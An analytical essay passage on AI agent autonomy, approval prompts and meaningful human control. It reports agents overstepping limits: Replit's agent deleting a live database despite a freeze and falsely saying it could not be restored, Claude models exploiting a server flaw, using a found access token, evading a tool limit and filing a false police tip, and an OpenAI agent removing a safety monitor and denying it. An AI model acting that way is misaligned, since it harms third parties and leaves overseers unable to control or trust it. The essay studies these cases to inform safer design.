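Even a model that is good at asking needs to know how much its user wants to be involved. Feng and colleagues proposed five levels of user involvement. They illustrated the levels with one agent, using the same model and tools each time, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

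| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plan the work and approve any action the agent proposes |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the research | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
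| Approver | Chooses the sources, data and report format, and asks for a yes or a password when needed | Approve or reject, and specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| Observer | Completes the report and works around any obstacle | Read the log and use an emergency off switch |

An agent writing a report asks a user who acts as a consultant what format it should have. If the user is instead an approver, the agent says it plans to write a casual document with bullet points and asks for confirmation. Confirming a plan is quicker than describing a format, but it also lets the user accept the agent's default without much thought.

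A single product can move between levels. A Claude Code user might edit a plan as a collaborator, then switch to auto mode and hear from the agent only when it gets stuck. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed certifying the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model and tools in a given setting. An outside body would test the agent and issue the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of these. This would help with Spinellis's concern that a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without notice.

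To find an agent's autonomy level, a tester would first run it without help. If it failed to reach a chosen score, the tester would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded. The least help it needed would determine its level. This procedure fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is separate from ability. A weak agent that never asked for anything would fail the first round and could get a low autonomy level, even though it acted without supervision.

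They also warned that the levels can exaggerate differences in risk. If a user approves with one click, an agent that needs approval to earn money is about as risky as one that can earn it by itself. This concern is realistic, since the testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands.

### Acting on intent when the instructions run out

No plan or list of permissions covers everything. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new version and added guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

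*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main passages on whether a model may act on what it thinks a user would want. Under the spec, a model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made".

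If a manager dictates a furious reply to a supplier, the agent can suggest waiting until morning or offer a calmer draft. If the manager still wants to send the original, the agent should not secretly soften it or pretend to have sent it. OpenAI has thus allowed objections but not the "sympathetic disobedience" that Brown and Duguid valued in human delegates. As in Milli and colleagues' simulations, an agent that defers carries out some mistaken orders but avoids overriding good ones it doesn't understand. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the agent faces the same difficulty as the Electric Elves, since sending nothing may also be against the manager's wishes.

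The new version also lets users explicitly set aside the rule about limiting side effects, which was previously a "root" rule that they could not override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but passed on an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Another addition bars a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action.

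Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little help with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

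### What has changed since the thresholds of 1993

Current agents suggest in some cases and act in others, as Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent did with its tell-me and do-it thresholds. They need more permission for actions that are hard to undo. Auto mode also uses a kind of threshold. Its quick first check blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of real cases of overstepping. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the first one blocked, which reduces false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent. The developer chooses this balance, whereas users of the calendar agent set their own thresholds.

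The calendar agent relied on similar past cases, whereas a language model can read an instruction and act on a request unlike any it has handled for that user. Anthropic wants auto mode to rely on what the user has authorised, and not to treat one approval as permission for similar actions later. Some of the second model's mistakes came from extending approvals in this way, as the calendar agent was supposed to do.

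Using a separate model to check the agent is also new. The calendar agent judged its own predictions, so whatever misled it about a meeting could also make it overconfident. A second model may catch such a mistake, although two models can share a weakness. The separate check also helps guard against attackers. A stranger's invitation could mislead the calendar agent about one meeting, but planted instructions can redirect a language-model agent to a different task.

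Maes and Kozierok's agent had to earn its user's trust before it could act on its own, but a new Claude Code user on most plans now starts in auto mode, relying on tests that Anthropic ran with other people. The tests cover far more cases than one person could watch, though they can't include the unwritten habits of that user's office. The user may not discover what the agent doesn't know about those habits until it has acted.

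## The debate over keeping a person's final decision in autonomous systems

Governments have argued since the early 2010s about how much of the decision to use force they may leave to a machine, and people now apply the terms of that argument to ordinary software agents. A mistake by an armed robot can kill people who had no say in its use, whereas a programmer who turns off an agent's approval prompts mainly puts their own project at risk.

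### Human control over weapons

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because the missile might hit before a sailor could approve the shot. A US Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can pick and attack targets with no further action by an operator, even if a supervisor can stop it.

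The directive permits such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many new types before development and again before use. American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" was meant to be flexible. A commander might exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The diplomats also distinguished judgment from control. Nobody steers a homing missile after launch, for example, but it is more likely than an unguided shell to hit the operator's intended target.

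In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began to call for "meaningful human control" over weapons. It argued that a machine should never use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. An approval step alone therefore doesn't meet the group's standard.

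An accident ten years earlier fits the group's description. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they were trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

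The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the group's phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- Tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

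The Patriot battery failed the first condition because its crew had every reason to spare a friendly jet, but the computer did not respond to the facts that made the jet friendly. The person who fired is easy to identify, but the second condition also requires someone who understood how readily the computer could mistake a jet for a missile, and the crew apparently did not.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A weapon or a mail agent could act alone and still be under meaningful human control, while one that waits for approval might not be. The tracking condition is very hard to meet, however. A weapon that responded to every reason a decent commander might have for holding fire would need something close to the commander's judgment, and there is no agreed way to measure how close a system comes to that.

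Diplomats have used looser language. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After later talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Involvement is a low standard, which the Patriot crew would have met. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

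### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, made a similar argument about software in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that the risk to people rises with the control a user gives up. They sorted agents into five levels. The last column here applies their levels to a supplier's request for a meeting.

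| Level | What the model controls | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarise the request |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Label the message an invitation, which triggers a standard reply |
| Tool call | How the program uses a function | Fill in the day and hour for a booking |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and when to stop | Check the calendar, reply and find a room |
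| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Write and run its own program for any of this |

The argument for keeping a person's final decision starts from the fact that language models produce false statements that look correct. If a system only produces text, its mistake is just a bad piece of text, but an agent that takes many steps can build on its own mistakes. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, an agent that takes fifty steps has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one error.

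Mitchell and colleagues see a further danger at the top level of autonomy, where an agent that writes and runs its own code may get around a safeguard in a way nobody foresaw. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can run, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" that would justify the risk of full autonomy, and recommended semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

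They considered the objection that fully autonomous systems could make up for human error or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, but answered that people should keep some control over even a very capable system. They accepted that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and earlier research. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so their claim that risk rises as people give up control is a reasoned judgment.

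Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts is a counterexample, since a second model stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. A user who lets the second model decide gives up control and is probably safer. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that such an agent still works within limits set by people. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude this agent. But programming agents now routinely write and run new code, so much depends on whether those constraints hold.

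Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a strong argument for leaving nuclear decisions to people. But the computers only supplied information, which the officers could check against other equipment. If they had had a single screen and a minute to decide, they would have been in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

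### More automation with more control

Shneiderman rejects the assumption that people must give up control to automate more. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay that begins with his 1997 debates with Maes, he looks forward to "greater human control of ever-increasing automation". A digital camera contains a lot of AI, but the photographer still gets the picture they want, and more advanced cameras offer more control.

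Shneiderman calls the alternative an "autonomy-first" approach, and blames it for stock market crashes, missile failures in the Iraq War, deaths involving self-driving cars and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In both Boeing crashes, which killed 346 people in all, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The pilots could have overruled the software by switching off the motor it was using, but Boeing had left the software out of their manuals, so they lacked the knowledge to do this in time. This supports Shneiderman's view that control depends on design as well as on who makes the final decision.

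Shneiderman also wants companies to report failures and near misses, and to put the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot. A recorder lets investigators find the cause of an accident so that designers can fix it, though it can't prevent the first accident.

Shneiderman's approach seems harder to apply when a person has no time to act. He writes that no weapon should be fully autonomous, even where there is a strong case for autonomy in defence. A sailor can't approve each burst from a Phalanx gun, so control must mean deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. That definition is sensible, but it brings his position close to the flexible American directive. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described also remains a problem, however good the controls are.

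By 2025, Maes had a similar complaint about design. Rogers reports in *AI Agents Are Here* that she was as optimistic as ever about personal automation, but thought "extremely naive" engineers were optimising agents technically while neglecting "human-design issues" in how people and computers interact. Agents were still easy to trick, and users trusted answers they should have doubted. She warned that this recklessness could bring another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse.

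In 1997, she had said that it was not a big deal if an agent suggested the wrong web page. Her later criticism is consistent with this, because agents can now do far more than suggest a page. The criticism also doesn't imply that a person should approve everything an agent does. An engineer could respond by improving what the agent reports, or by making the agent's mistakes easier to notice and undo.

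### Setting autonomy task by task

Another group would decide case by case how much freedom to give an agent, based on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Maes proposed this in 1995, Horvitz's thresholds express it numerically, and Spinellis defends a version of it for current agents. The American directive takes a similar approach to weapons.

The best argument for having agents ask only about irreversible actions is that people have limited attention. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, about 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask about once in every 125 actions, and a person might read each question. Asking about all 125 would use up the person's attention on harmless ones.

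Someone has to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and the same action can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. A command that clears a test database can also wipe a company's customer records. A click on "submit" can run a search or send a statement to the police. Designers can make the agent ask whenever it is unsure whether an action is harmless, but this means more prompts.

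Estimates of harm may also depend on who makes them. A company that tests an agent on other people's websites may consider a stray form trivial, while the people who receive it may not. Small harms can accumulate, as with the Electric Elves' repeated delays.

### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person a designer leaves in charge of an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even though that person may have had little real control over what went wrong. She compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

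One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, made the problem worse, and received much of the blame.

A self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for using software that did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings.

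Vasquez bore some of the blame, because watching the road was the job. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert for hours while the car mostly drove itself, and Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people are bad at this. Green later made a similar criticism of policies that rely on officials to approve an algorithm's decisions.

Elish's argument is better read as a case for matching responsibility to control than as a case for removing the person. Removing the person could be seen as more honest and would prevent unfair blame, but it might leave nobody answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also supports matching responsibility to control, since the person who understands a system well enough to answer for it may be an engineer or a manager instead of the operator.

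### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit runs an online service where people create software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application. He had delegated the programming to the agent, which could also change the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

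Lemkin found the loss himself and posted the agent's messages online. When he questioned the agent, it admitted running the command and said it had panicked. A language model can produce such an explanation without any insight into what caused its mistake. The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data. He recovered the records with Replit's rollback feature, but he lost time because of the error and could have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

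Lemkin had already asked for an approval step, but only through an instruction to the model, and he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. If the software had paused the command until he confirmed that he wanted to erase the live database, he would almost certainly have refused, since he had decided that nothing should change. A vaguer confirmation prompt about applying database changes might not have helped.

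Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones, which protects users whether or not anyone reads a prompt. It also worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing anything.

Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably cite this case, because Lemkin had given the agent more access than it needed. The case also supports setting limits by task, since erasing live data is an obvious action to restrict. Some people online blamed Lemkin for trusting the agent, as Elish might have predicted. He deserves part of the blame because he chose to use it on valuable data, but only Replit could have enforced the freeze.

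### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a wider range of mistakes by the company's Claude models, which exploited software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, reached restricted data and evaded a limit on one of their own tools. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

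Park's Korean account of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), gives examples of all four behaviors. The last column is a judgment about what an approval step would have done.

| What stood in Claude's way | What Claude did | Would an approval step have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific tool on a university's server returned an error | Used a flaw in the server's software to run the calculation there | Probably, but only if the prompt explained the flaw |
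| A practice form did not open | Went to the real form | Yes, since submitting a form is a single visible step |
| A local government's map data required an access token | Found a token in the site's settings and queried the server directly | Only if the reviewer knew that access was restricted |
| A tool rejected long web addresses | Shortened them with a free public service | Probably not, because a short link looks harmless |

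In the cases that the report describes in detail, Claude was doing ordinary tasks such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms. Each time, it had an acceptable goal but chose an unacceptable method. A reviewer who sees only the next command may not be able to tell an acceptable method from an unacceptable one.

The best-known case involved a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic had let Claude choose both the tasks and how to do them, so nobody had asked for a tip and no instruction prohibited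 one.

A person who saw the completed form would surely have refused to send it, but there was probably nobody to ask. Park explains that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to detect rare behaviour. If the company ran 100 tasks 1,000 times each, and one run in 2,000 submitted a real form, it would send 50 of them. Nobody could watch all 100,000 runs, and a reviewer who had to approve every submission would soon be as tired as Anthropic's testers. Blocking submissions to real sites, or using copies of the sites, would work better.

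Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring, and said it was changing Claude's training. Park adds that clearer statements of what the model could do might have prevented some of the failures, though Anthropic pointed out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Clear instructions are not always enough either. In another case Fortune mentions, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

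The police had to trace the false tip and answer questions about it. The burden was small because the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. If it had reached a detective, it could have taken time from a real lead. Anthropic described the impact of all its cases as "minimal". The police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and said that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

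Anthropic found most of its cases in a review of past run records that it began in July. It told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Claude had sent the tip 81 days earlier, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's anger at the delay. Shneiderman's activity logs would not have shortened the delay by themselves, because Anthropic already had a record of the run. Somebody had to read that record and tell the police, who could not see it or stop the agent.
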